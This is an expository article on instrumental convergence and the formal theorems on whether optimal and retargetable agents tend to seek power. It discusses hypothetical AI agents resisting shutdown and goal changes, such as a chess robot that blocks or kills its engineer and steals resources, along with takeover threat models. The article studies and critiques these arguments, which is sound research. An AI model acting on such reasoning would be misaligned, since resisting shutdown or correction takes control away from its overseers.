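# Does Power-Seeking Arise Across Broad Classes of Decision-Makers?

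## What it would mean for power-seeking to be generic

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as survival, money or computing power, serve most of the goals that an agent could have. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, whether a person, a company or an AI system. If the claim is true, agents with very different aims would pursue the same few things. The claim has become central to debates about AI risk because nobody knows in advance what a future system will value. If most goals give an agent a reason to gather resources and stay in operation, a future system will probably have that reason too. This could put it in conflict with people, who need the same resources and may want to switch it off.

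Writers usually group these means under "power", informally the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of money, which helps with many goals, and of a person in physical restraints, who can pursue hardly any. Survival is one of these means because a dead agent can't bring about anything. The word "power" came into the discussion fairly late. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) notes that it plays little explicit role in the two works that most later writers start from, one by Steve Omohundro and one by Nick Bostrom.

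### The informal argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, built the argument around a chess robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible. The robot wins no more games once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computation, and money for chess books and tutors, would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire both. Nobody has to program in a wish to survive, because it follows from the goal of winning and some ability to plan. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro extended the reasoning to breaking into computers, robbing banks and killing an engineer who keeps trying to unplug the robot, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. The robot would even resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them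 in advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like hunger. His counterexample, filing a tax return, illustrates the general idea well. Hardly anyone values filing for its own sake, but a banker and a novelist will both do it because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

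His own statement, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning and information, better technology, and resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can infer little about a system's final goals from its intelligence, and convergent means are one of the few ways left to predict what it will do.

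### Goals, lotteries and policies

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For the robot, winning at chess is a final goal and getting electricity is an instrumental one.

A utility function expresses final goals as numbers. It assigns one number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent values more. Since actions rarely lead to one certain outcome, decision theorists describe each available plan as a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility *u* of each outcome *o* by its probability *p*, adds up the products and picks the plan with the largest total:

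EU = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + …

Suppose, for illustration, that the chess robot assigns a utility of 1 to a future with many wins and 0 to a future with none. If it lets the engineer unplug it, it gets 0 for certain. If it tries to block the engineer and has a 30% chance of success, its expected utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The robot therefore tries to block the engineer, even though it will probably fail, because its calculation counts only wins.

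Much of the formal work uses a different model, the Markov decision process or MDP. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies which action to take in each state. A policy's score is the sum of the rewards the agent receives, usually discounted so that a reward *t* steps in the future is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher.

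The smallest version of the robot's situation has two states, On and Off. From On, the robot can stay on or let the engineer switch it off, and once off it can't return to On. Suppose On has a reward of 1, Off has a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. Staying on forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while accepting shutdown immediately earns only the first 1, so the optimal policy is to stay on. If the two rewards are swapped, staying on forever earns 0 and shutting down immediately earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the optimal policy is to shut down immediately.

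### What "most agents seek power" leaves open

Anyone who claims that most agents seek power has to specify how those agents make decisions, what environments they act in, which goals they might have, and how to count a majority of those goals.

A decision rule is how an agent turns its valuation of options into a choice. Examples include maximising expected utility and satisficing, which means settling for any option that is good enough. Omohundro expects advanced systems to become maximisers. In a talk on his paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. That person will travel in circles, using time and energy on every leg without ever ending up better off by their own standards. A system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove a flaw like that. Bostrom doubts that this reason applies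 so generally, since an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it expects to meet nobody clever enough to exploit them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers two rules that are far from maximising. One picks at random, and the other, a "stubborn" rule, makes the same choice whatever goal the agent has, so an agent following it could choose shutdown even when it has every reason to avoid it.

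The environment matters just as much, because a goal can be convergent in one environment and not in another. Bostrom gives several cases in which his own list fails. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that arrives after its rivals have secured all the resources within reach may have nothing left to acquire. In a footnote, he describes the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He also says that other powerful agents complicate matters in ways that nobody fully understands yet. A proof about a single agent in a small, fully visible world may therefore not hold in a world with many agents.

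Bostrom's examples of goals range from counting the grains of sand on Boracay to calculating the decimals of pi. Even a goal that looks easy to finish can give an agent an open-ended use for resources. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using extra resources to recheck the count, provided that checking has no relevant downside and no other action offers more expected utility. But some unusual goals would lead an agent to overwrite its own goals, which most agents would guard. Omohundro's example is a utility function that rewards a system for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. The format of a goal can also limit what an agent cares about. Tarsney objects that earlier theorems assume an agent that maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards, as in an MDP. Because such a sum scores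 each moment separately, it cannot express a concern for how an outcome came about unless the states themselves include a record of the past.

In the model with two states, the count is a tie, since one arrangement of the rewards favours staying on and the other favours shutdown. The tie breaks once the agent has more than one thing to do while alive. Turner and Tadepalli work this out for a simplified Pac-Man, who can either die to a ghost or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are given the values 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order, two of the six arrangements favour death and four favour survival, because a fruit has the highest value. Tarsney instead draws a utility function at random, from any probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities in advance and gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between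 everything. Both methods treat possible goals impartially when the agent's actual goal is unknown. But developers train systems on particular tasks, and if training makes some goals much more likely than others, what is true of most possible goals may not be true of most goals that real systems have.

A claim can be very general in one of these respects and narrow in another, so calling one result "more general" than another says little unless the respect is specified. Omohundro says in his talk that he does not care what a system's goal is, or whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. That is a very broad claim about design, but his argument relies on planning and expected utility, so it covers a system only to the extent that the system approximates one particular decision rule. The first general theorem on the subject, which Turner and colleagues published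 in its best-known form in 2021, covers a wide range of reward functions but only optimal policies in finite MDPs.

### Three claims of rising strength

The word "seek" is still ambiguous. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims and an inference from one to the other, and gives the claims separate names.

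Goal Realization is the claim that several things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Applied to power, this means that power would be useful. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad uses himself as an example of the gap between the two claims. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people.

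The chess robot example shows the same gap. Suppose the robot's utility function also subtracts 0.5 for harming the engineer, and that trying to block the engineer causes harm whether or not it works. The plan to block, which came to 0.3, now comes to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is worse than the 0 from letting the engineer pull the plug. The robot therefore allows the shutdown, even though staying on is exactly as useful for chess as it was before.

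Omohundro's chess robot robs the bank and Thorstad does not, although both writers agree that the money would help, because the two agents differ in what else they care about. Omohundro himself attributes the robot's behavior to a utility function that values only chess, and he recommends building systems with cooperative goals. One of the main disagreements in the debate is whether the robot or Thorstad is the better model of an advanced AI system.

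The strongest claim Thorstad considers, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. People often want things without going to extremes to get them. Thorstad very much hopes that his employer will pay him every month, but many fewer people would rob a bank for money than hope to be paid, and almost nobody tries to gain total and permanent control over humanity. He thinks most people refrain from trying partly because they find world domination unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

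People use the label "instrumental convergence" for different claims. Thorstad collects several recent definitions on which it means only that certain subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals, which is Goal Realization. Two writers can therefore both accept instrumental convergence and disagree completely about what to expect from an AI system. A proof that more options are worth more under most goals bears directly on Goal Realization. Goal Pursuit requires further premises about how agents decide and what else they value, and the catastrophic version also requires a premise about the amount of power involved. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments, including the theorems, fail to establish the catastrophic version.

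### Generic and idiosyncratic incentives

An incentive is generic if it holds for most members of a stated class of agents under a stated way of counting them, and idiosyncratic if it depends on the particular content of one agent's goal. The test is to hold the agent's situation fixed, replace its final goal with others from the class, and check whether the incentive remains. The chess robot has reason to buy chess books and to acquire computing power. If its goal were instead to calculate the decimals of pi, the books would be useless but the computing power would not. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives a similar example with diamonds and paperclips, which have almost nothing in common as end results. The best way of transporting energy to make one is still likely to resemble the best way of transporting energy to make the other.

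The same behaviour can come from either kind of incentive. A dictator who loves ruling for its own sake has an idiosyncratic incentive to seek power. Bostrom makes the same distinction about survival: humans often seem to place some final value on staying alive, whereas an artificial agent with no such value would still have an instrumental reason to survive under a fairly wide range of conditions. Thorstad describes an experimental example of the idiosyncratic kind. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it acquired the goal of collecting keys as well as opening chests. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. This looks like hoarding resources, but it is not evidence for instrumental convergence, because the agent was no longer collecting the keys as a means to anything.

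## The first theorem: optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes

Turner and colleagues presented the first general theorem on power-seeking at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Some researchers had argued that only evolution gives a creature a survival instinct, so people who expect one in an AI system are projecting human traits onto it. Turner and colleagues tested this by fixing an environment, leaving the agent's reward function open, and asking which actions are optimal for most reward functions. If avoiding shutdown is optimal for most of them, the incentive to avoid it comes from the environment and does not depend on a survival instinct.

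### Options as visit distributions

In a Markov decision process, a policy affects an agent's score only through which states the agent visits and when. The policy's discounted visit distribution lists the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit *t* steps in the future counting as γ^*t*. The policy's score is the sum, over all states, of this weighted count times the state's reward.

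With a γ of 0.9, the robot with two states, On and Off, has a visit distribution of 10 for On and 0 for Off if it stays on forever. If it accepts shutdown immediately, the distribution is 1 for On and 9 for Off. Every distribution adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so policies differ only in how they divide this total among the states.

Turner and colleagues treat the set of all visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there. This set depends on the environment and the discount rate but not on the agent's goal, so they can compare two states without knowing that goal.

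### The definition of POWER

The paper treats power as the ability to achieve goals in general. To measure it at a state *s*, take a probability distribution over reward functions, work out how well an optimal policy would do from *s* under each of them, and average the results. The full definition makes two corrections to this average:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a reward function drawn from the distribution, *V*(*s*, γ) is the score of an optimal policy for *R* that starts in *s*, and E is the average over draws of *R*.

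The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward of the current state, because the agent receives it whatever it does next and so has no control over it. Without the factor (1 − γ)/γ, the scores of a far-sighted agent would grow without limit as γ approached 1. The weights on future rewards, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the inverse turns the total into an average reward per step.

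Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and receives that state's reward at every step. The state's POWER is therefore the expected value of one draw, 1/2. This is the lowest possible value, and it applies to any state that leaves the agent no choices.

Now suppose the agent can choose between two end states and stays forever in the one it picks. An optimal agent picks the one with the higher reward, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below *x* is *x*², which gives an average of 2/3. With *n* end states the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), so three end states give 3/4. Each additional end state adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6 and the third adds 1/12. If the agent needs several steps to reach an end state, its POWER approaches these averages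 as γ approaches 1, because the rewards along the way matter less and less.

At a given state and discount rate, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a next state with more POWER. Power-seeking in this sense is always relative to another action. An agent can gain POWER with one step and give it up with the next.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The paper's main example has eight states. From Start, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or go to a shutdown state, Off. It can never return to Start. The left room has a doorway, A, and two inner states, A1 and A2. The right room has a doorway, B, and two inner states, B1 and B2. From either doorway, the agent can step to either inner state of that room. In the right room, it can stay in B1 or B2 indefinitely or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in A1, but from A2 it must move to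 A1 at the next step.

With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, Off has a POWER of 1/2. Doorway B has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of two states. Doorway A has a POWER of 7/12. The agent there can settle in A1, for an average reward of 1/2, or alternate between A1 and A2. Alternating is better only if A2 has the higher reward, and it then adds half the difference between the two rewards. Averaged over all reward draws, the option to alternate adds 1/12.

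These numbers depend on the uniform distribution. To get a result that does not, Turner and colleagues compare the rooms' options directly. An agent that enters the left room has four possible visit distributions:

- go to A1 and stay there
- go to A1 and then alternate with A2
- go to A2, then to A1, and stay there
- go to A2 and then alternate with A1

Swapping the labels A and B, A1 and B1, and A2 and B2 turns each of the left room's options into one of the right room's, so the right room's options contain a copy of the left room's. In general, one set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of state labels turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one.

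The right room also has two options with no counterpart on the left. The agent can go to B2 and stay, or it can go to B1 first and then stay in B2. The detour through B1 is never the only best plan, because an agent that prefers B2 to B1 would go straight to B2. Going straight to B2 and staying there is the only best plan for some reward functions, so the right room has strictly more options in the sense the theorem requires.

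### What "most" counts

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions obtained by permuting which state gets which reward. In the paper, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true of at least as many members as its opposite is, not counting members for which neither is true. The definition also covers uncertainty about the reward function, since one can permute a probability distribution over reward functions in the same way.

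We can count a small orbit by hand. Suppose γ is 0.9, and one or two states in the two-room environment have a reward of 1 while the rest have a reward of 0. The table shows which first move is best.

| States with a reward of 1 | Permutations | Only right is best | Only left is best | Only Off is best | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 28 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

When one state has the reward, left and right tie at three each. This still satisfies the definition, which requires only that right's count be at least as high as left's. When two states have it, right leads by 10 to 8. "Most" can therefore mean a slim majority or, in some orbits, no majority.

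The proof that right never loses uses the same label swap. Suppose some reward function makes the left room better than the right room. Exchange the rewards of A and B, of A1 and B1, and of A2 and B2. The right room now offers everything that the left room offered before, at the same rewards, and possibly something better. The left room now offers only part of what the right room offered before. The right room has become the better one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, writes the argument as a chain of inequalities:

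best on the right after the swap ≥ best on the left before > best on the right before ≥ best on the left after

Two different reward functions remain different after the swap. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many members favour right as favour left.

### The two main results

The first main result is that if the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. This holds at every discount rate. The distributions must be bounded, meaning that rewards cannot be arbitrarily large, so that the averages exist.

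The other main result compares two actions at the same state, assuming that the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other. The action with the larger set of options then tends to be optimal, meaning that for most distributions it is at least as likely to be optimal as the other action. This requires that the agent cannot reach the states involved by taking any third action. Otherwise, swapping the rewards would also change the value of that third action, and the pairing argument could fail. The action with the larger set also tends to seek more POWER if the agent cannot return to its current state after taking the action with the smaller set.

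Both results become stricter if the larger set includes an additional option, such as staying in B2, that is the only best plan for some reward function. The reverse claim is then false, so the two sides cannot tie in every orbit. In the two-room environment, all these conditions hold at every discount rate when comparing going right with going left.

Shutdown needs a separate argument because no relabelling turns a plan to shut down exactly into a plan to enter a room. An agent that chooses Off is in its final state from the next step onwards, whereas an agent that enters a room has to pass through a doorway first. The doorway's reward matters less as the agent becomes more far-sighted, so Turner and colleagues prove another theorem for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run (γ = 1). Its options are the long-run shares of time that an agent can spend in each state.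 If one set of options contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the remaining options worth counting, agents tend to choose an option from the larger set.

It follows that such agents tend not to end up in any one particular state where they could stay forever. A shutdown state is one such state, and an agent in it cannot reach the others. In the two-room environment with independent uniform rewards, going right is best in the long run for about 47% of reward functions, which is more than going left (29%) or shutting down (24%) but not a majority.

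The same reasoning applies to the full dynamics of Pac-Man, in a position where moving left means being killed by a ghost. Death leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run outcomes. Agents that maximise average reward therefore tend not to go left, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's score. The theorem covers where agents end up, not how they get there. For example, a robot in a room tends not to stay in the exact centre forever, but it may well pass through the centre or stop there for a while.

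### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal agents do not seek POWER simply by definition, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in Appendix B of their paper. The claim may seem true by definition because POWER measures how well an agent can achieve goals, and an optimal agent achieves its goal as well as possible.

An agent starts in a state *s*₁ and can go north to *s*₂ or north-east to *s*₃. It can eventually settle in any of three ways from *s*₂, but in only two of those ways from *s*₃. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the POWER of *s*₂ is 3/4 and that of *s*₃ is 2/3, so going north seeks more POWER. But going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and going north-east for the other 2/3.

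The reason is that *s*₂ leads to only one outcome that *s*₃ doesn't. If that outcome is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time, the agent should go north. Otherwise the best outcome is one that *s*₃ also offers, and going through *s*₂ would only delay it. POWER at *s*₂ counts all three outcomes, including the two that the agent could have reached more directly.

The failure extends beyond the uniform distribution. *s*₂ has at least as much POWER as *s*₃ for most distributions over reward functions, since it gives access to everything *s*₃ does and more. But going north does not tend to be optimal, even in the paper's weak sense of "most". When rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has a single member. Going north would have to satisfy the optimality condition for that member to count as a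 tendency across every orbit, and here it does not.

The claim about behaviour has counterexamples, so it is not a tautology. The charge of tautology is stronger against the result that more options mean more POWER, because adding an option can never make the best available option worse. That result's contribution is the relabelling, which makes it possible to compare rooms that have no states in common.

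The counterexample also shows why the conditions matter. Both actions at *s*₁ can lead to the two shared outcomes, whereas the long-run theorem applies most directly to a fork where each action leads to outcomes that the other rules out. At such a fork, the action with the larger set of outcomes tends both to lead to more POWER and to be optimal. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. The counterexample rules out any theorem that agents seek POWER at every opportunity.

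### Why the theorem is narrow

The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. A Pac-Man player sees the whole screen, but in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything relevant. Turner and colleagues list partial observability among the problems they leave to future work.

The agent also has to be exactly optimal. The paper's Appendix C describes how this assumption can mislead. A person could in principle follow a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. The appendix also describes an agent with 10^(10^10) possible actions and a choice between two states. At one, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. At the other, two of the actions each lead to a different end state, and all the rest lead to a third. With uniform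 rewards and γ = 1, the state with three end states has higher POWER, at 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it can reach only one end state from there, compared with two from the other state.

Turner and colleagues propose a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about, but their main theorems do not use it. They concede that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their key conclusions to still hold. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later replaced the optimality requirement with a weaker condition on how agents make decisions.

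In the theorem, a goal is an assignment of rewards to states, and every permutation of those rewards (together, the goal's orbit) counts equally, though according to a footnote in the paper, people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Thorstad objects that facts about an agent's permuted goals reveal little about what the agent will do.

Environmental symmetry may be the hardest condition to meet. The results that hold at every discount rate need one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, and the paper describes such symmetries as hard to satisfy. Suppose the left room's floor is slippery, so the agent sometimes fails to move, while the right room's floor is dry. The right room may still look like the better place to have options, but relabelling its states no longer reproduces the left room exactly. The long-run theorem is less strict because it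 ignores what happens along the way. It suits environments with repeated structure, such as a building with three similar rooms that a robot can move between reliably. Irregular randomness can still break the match, and the paper has no result for sets of options that match only approximately.

The paper's discussion of AI risk goes further than its proofs. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but the theorem includes no other agents, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else. Turner went further in his thesis, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world.

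He has since become much more sceptical about what the results mean for real systems. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post on them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role reward functions play in training.

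## Replacing optimality with retargetability

The 2021 theorem applies only to exactly optimal agents, but the main step of its proof, swapping rewards between the left and right rooms, depends little on optimality. Turner and Tadepalli show that this step works for any procedure whose choice such a swap can change, however badly it optimises. They call these procedures retargetable. Their theorem doesn't require optimal policies or a Markov decision process.

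### Pac-Man's six goals

In the simplified Pac-Man game, let A be the set containing only death, and B the set containing the two fruits, a cherry and an apple. The table lists the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0:

| Goal | Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| *u* with death and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| *u* with death and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
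| *v* | 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| *v* with death and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| *v* with death and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Each of the two goals that favour death has two partner goals that favour survival, and no partner is shared, so four goals favour survival and two favour death.

This count doesn't require the agent to have a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli treat a decision procedure as a function that takes a parameter θ and assigns a probability to each set of outcomes. In one of their examples, θ is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the procedure picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the choice from death to survival, so five settings favour survival and one favours death.

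"Power" has a looser meaning here than in the 2021 theorem. The new theorem contains no measure of power, and A and B can be any two sets. Turner and Tadepalli call it power-seeking when an agent heads for the larger set, because Pac-Man has options only while he is alive.

### Orbits and retargetability

Let Θ be the set of parameters under consideration, and let f(A | θ) and f(B | θ) be the scores that the procedure gives to A and B under θ. The scores are usually probabilities, though the theorem allows any real numbers. A permutation φ rearranges *d* items, such as the outcomes, and φ·θ is the parameter after the rearrangement. The orbit of θ consists of all the rearrangements of θ that lie in Θ:

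Orbit(θ) = {φ·θ : φ is a permutation of the *d* items} ∩ Θ

The procedure favours B over A "for most parameters with factor *n*" if the following holds in every orbit:

(number of members with f(B) > f(A)) ≥ *n* × (number of members with f(B) < f(A))

A factor of 1 gives the 2021 definition of "most". The Pac-Man table has a factor of 2.

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if one permutation φ reverses every choice of A. In symbols, for every θ in Θ:

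if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

This definition assumes that Θ includes every permutation of its members. In the Pac-Man example, swapping death and cherry satisfies the definition. Simple retargetability always gives a factor of at least 1. No permutation works in the opposite direction, because it would have to turn four survival goals into two death goals, and a permutation never turns two different goals into the same one.

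To get a larger factor, we need several permutations that do not duplicate each other's work. A procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, we can choose permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions. They apply to every θ and θ′ in the orbit that favour A:

- Retargeting: each permutation changes the choice from A to B, so f(A | φᵢ·θ) < f(B | φᵢ·θ) for every *i*.
- Admissibility: each permuted parameter is one of those under consideration, so φᵢ·θ ∈ Θ for every *i*.
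- Distinctness: two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points, so φᵢ·θ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever *i* ≠ *j*.

### The counting argument

Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem 3.6 is that an *n*-fold retargetable procedure favours B over A for most parameters with factor *n*.

The proof starts with any orbit in which *a* members favour A. Applying φ₁ to these members gives *a* different parameters, because φ₁ can be undone. These parameters all lie in the same orbit, by admissibility, and favour B, by the retargeting condition. Doing the same with φ₂ through φₙ gives *n* batches of *a* parameters in total, and by distinctness no parameter appears in two batches. The orbit therefore has at least *n* × *a* members that favour B.

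We can turn the factor into a share of the orbit. Let *b* be the number of members that favour B and *t* the number of ties. Since *b* ≥ *na*, it follows that *a* ≤ (*b* + *t*)/*n*, and so:

(*b* + *t*)/(*a* + *b* + *t*) ≥ *n*/(*n* + 1)

With a factor of 2, at least two-thirds of each orbit favours B or is tied, and ties can make up most of that share. For example, the utilities 10, 10 and 0 have only three different arrangements. Survival is strictly better when death gets the 0. In the other two arrangements, death ties with one of the fruits, and an agent that breaks ties at random is equally likely to die or survive. Only a third of the orbit strictly favours survival, but the guarantee still holds because no arrangement favours death.

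The factor also shows that having more options strengthens the tendency, which the 2021 paper had left open. In the two-room environment, an agent can stay forever in Off or in any of three other states (A1, B1 and B2). Swapping Off's reward with each of theirs gives a factor of 3. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can therefore avoid shutdown without loss under at least three-quarters of the reward functions in every orbit, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. For the full game of Pac-Man, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

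Orbit majorities do not always form a ranking, however. Suppose three options have these probabilities under the three members of an orbit:

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Y | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Z | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

X beats Y under two of the three members, Y beats Z under two, and Z beats X under two. Majority voting can produce the same cycle. So proving that a procedure tends to choose X over Y and Y over Z does not, in general, prove that it tends to choose X over Z.

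### Procedures that fail the test

The "stubborn" rule fails the retargeting condition if its fixed choice is death, because no rearrangement of the goal can change that choice.

A procedure that always picks the cherry also ignores its goal, but it passes because the conditions apply only to parameters that favour A, and it has none. Picking one of the three outcomes at random passes for the same reason, since survival has probability 2/3 under every goal. Passing the test therefore does not show that an agent has any interest in power, or that its goal affects what it does.

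Turner and Tadepalli also construct a procedure that fails only on distinctness. The goal assigns the values 1, 2 and 3 to death, cherry and apple. The procedure favours death if the values, listed in that order, are exactly one swap away from 1, 2, 3:

| Goal that favours death | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
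| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

Both swaps turn every death goal into a survival goal, but they produce the same three survival goals. The orbit therefore splits three to three, so half of it favours survival, not the two-thirds that a factor of 2 would give.

### Copies of the smaller set

Theorem 3.6 has a short proof because its assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. It is harder to show that a particular procedure meets those assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli do this for a large family of procedures that depend on the values of outcomes and not on their labels. For example, if death and the cherry swap values, they also swap probabilities, and the apple's probability stays the same. Satisficers belong to this family, as do several other rules that do not fully maximise.

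Suppose such a procedure favours death under θ, and let φ swap death and cherry. Then:

p(B | φ·θ) ≥ p(cherry | φ·θ) = p(death | θ) > p(B | θ) ≥ p(cherry | θ) = p(death | φ·θ)

The procedure therefore favours survival after the swap. The chain has the same form as the one for optimal agents in Turner's thesis, but it uses probabilities of being chosen instead of the best achievable scores.

Distinctness also follows. Suppose θ and θ′ both favour death, and that swapping death with the cherry in θ gives the same goal, ψ, as swapping death with the apple in θ′. The apple is as likely under ψ as death is under θ′, because the second swap exchanges them. The apple is also as likely under ψ as under θ, because the first swap doesn't affect it. Since θ favours death over both fruits together, death must be more likely under θ than under θ′. The same reasoning with the fruits exchanged shows that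 death must be more likely under θ′ than under θ, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't apply to the procedure that failed on distinctness, because there swapping death and the cherry also changes the apple's score.

The general version of the argument requires B to contain *n* copies of A. This means there are *n* relabellings, each made up of swaps, and each turns A into a different part of B while leaving the other copies as they were. The relabellings must also leave the whole menu of options unchanged.

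B can have more options than A and still be chosen under fewer goals. Suppose that a surviving Pac-Man can no longer choose his fruit. One plan gives him the cherry with a 60% chance and the apple with a 40% chance, and another plan reverses the odds. Survival still offers two options and death only one, but relabelling the outcomes cannot turn certain death into a gamble. Now assign utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the cherry, the apple and death in each of the six possible ways. Death has a utility of 10 or 9 in four of them, and a utility maximiser chooses death in all four because the better gamble is worth at most 0.6 × 10 = 6.

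The theorem also counts only whole copies. If A has two outcomes and B has three others, B contains one full copy of A with one outcome left over, so the theorem gives a factor of 1. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the factor for optimal choice is actually 3/2.

### Choosing a move or choosing an outcome

A and B can be sets of immediate actions as well as sets of final outcomes, and this can reverse what the theorem implies about survival. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game set in a temple full of traps. The player starts at the top of a ladder and can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Only "down" descends the ladder. Suppose every other move leads to death.

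Suppose an agent assigns a different number to each of five moves and makes the move with the highest number. Five numbers can be arranged in 120 ways. "Down" gets the highest number in 24 of them and one of the four fatal moves gets it in the other 96, so the agent dies under four-fifths of its possible goals.

Now suppose the agent assigns the numbers to final outcomes. For illustration, let death be one outcome and let the ladder lead to four others, any of which the agent can reach. Death gets the highest number in 24 of the 120 arrangements, and an outcome that requires the ladder gets it in the other 96, so this agent survives under four-fifths of its possible goals. The theorem gives a factor of 4 in both cases.

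The same difference appears with random choice. A player who presses a random button survives one time in five, but one who picks a random final outcome and then carries out a plan to reach it survives four times in five. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

Retargetability therefore leads to power-seeking only if the agent's goal concerns outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions among the situations where their results are not concerning or do not apply. They add that it seems less useful in practice. One likely reason is that a designer who has to put a value on each action must already know which actions are good.

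For goals about outcomes, the question is whether an agent will leave the game's first room within 1,000 steps. The agent's goal assigns a reward to each screen it could see at the last step, and it picks a screen with the highest reward. Far more of these screens require leaving the room, because leaving gives access to other rooms and to more combinations of items and points. The factor is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down. This slightly understates the tendency, since an agent could leave, come back and finish on a screen it could have reached without leaving.

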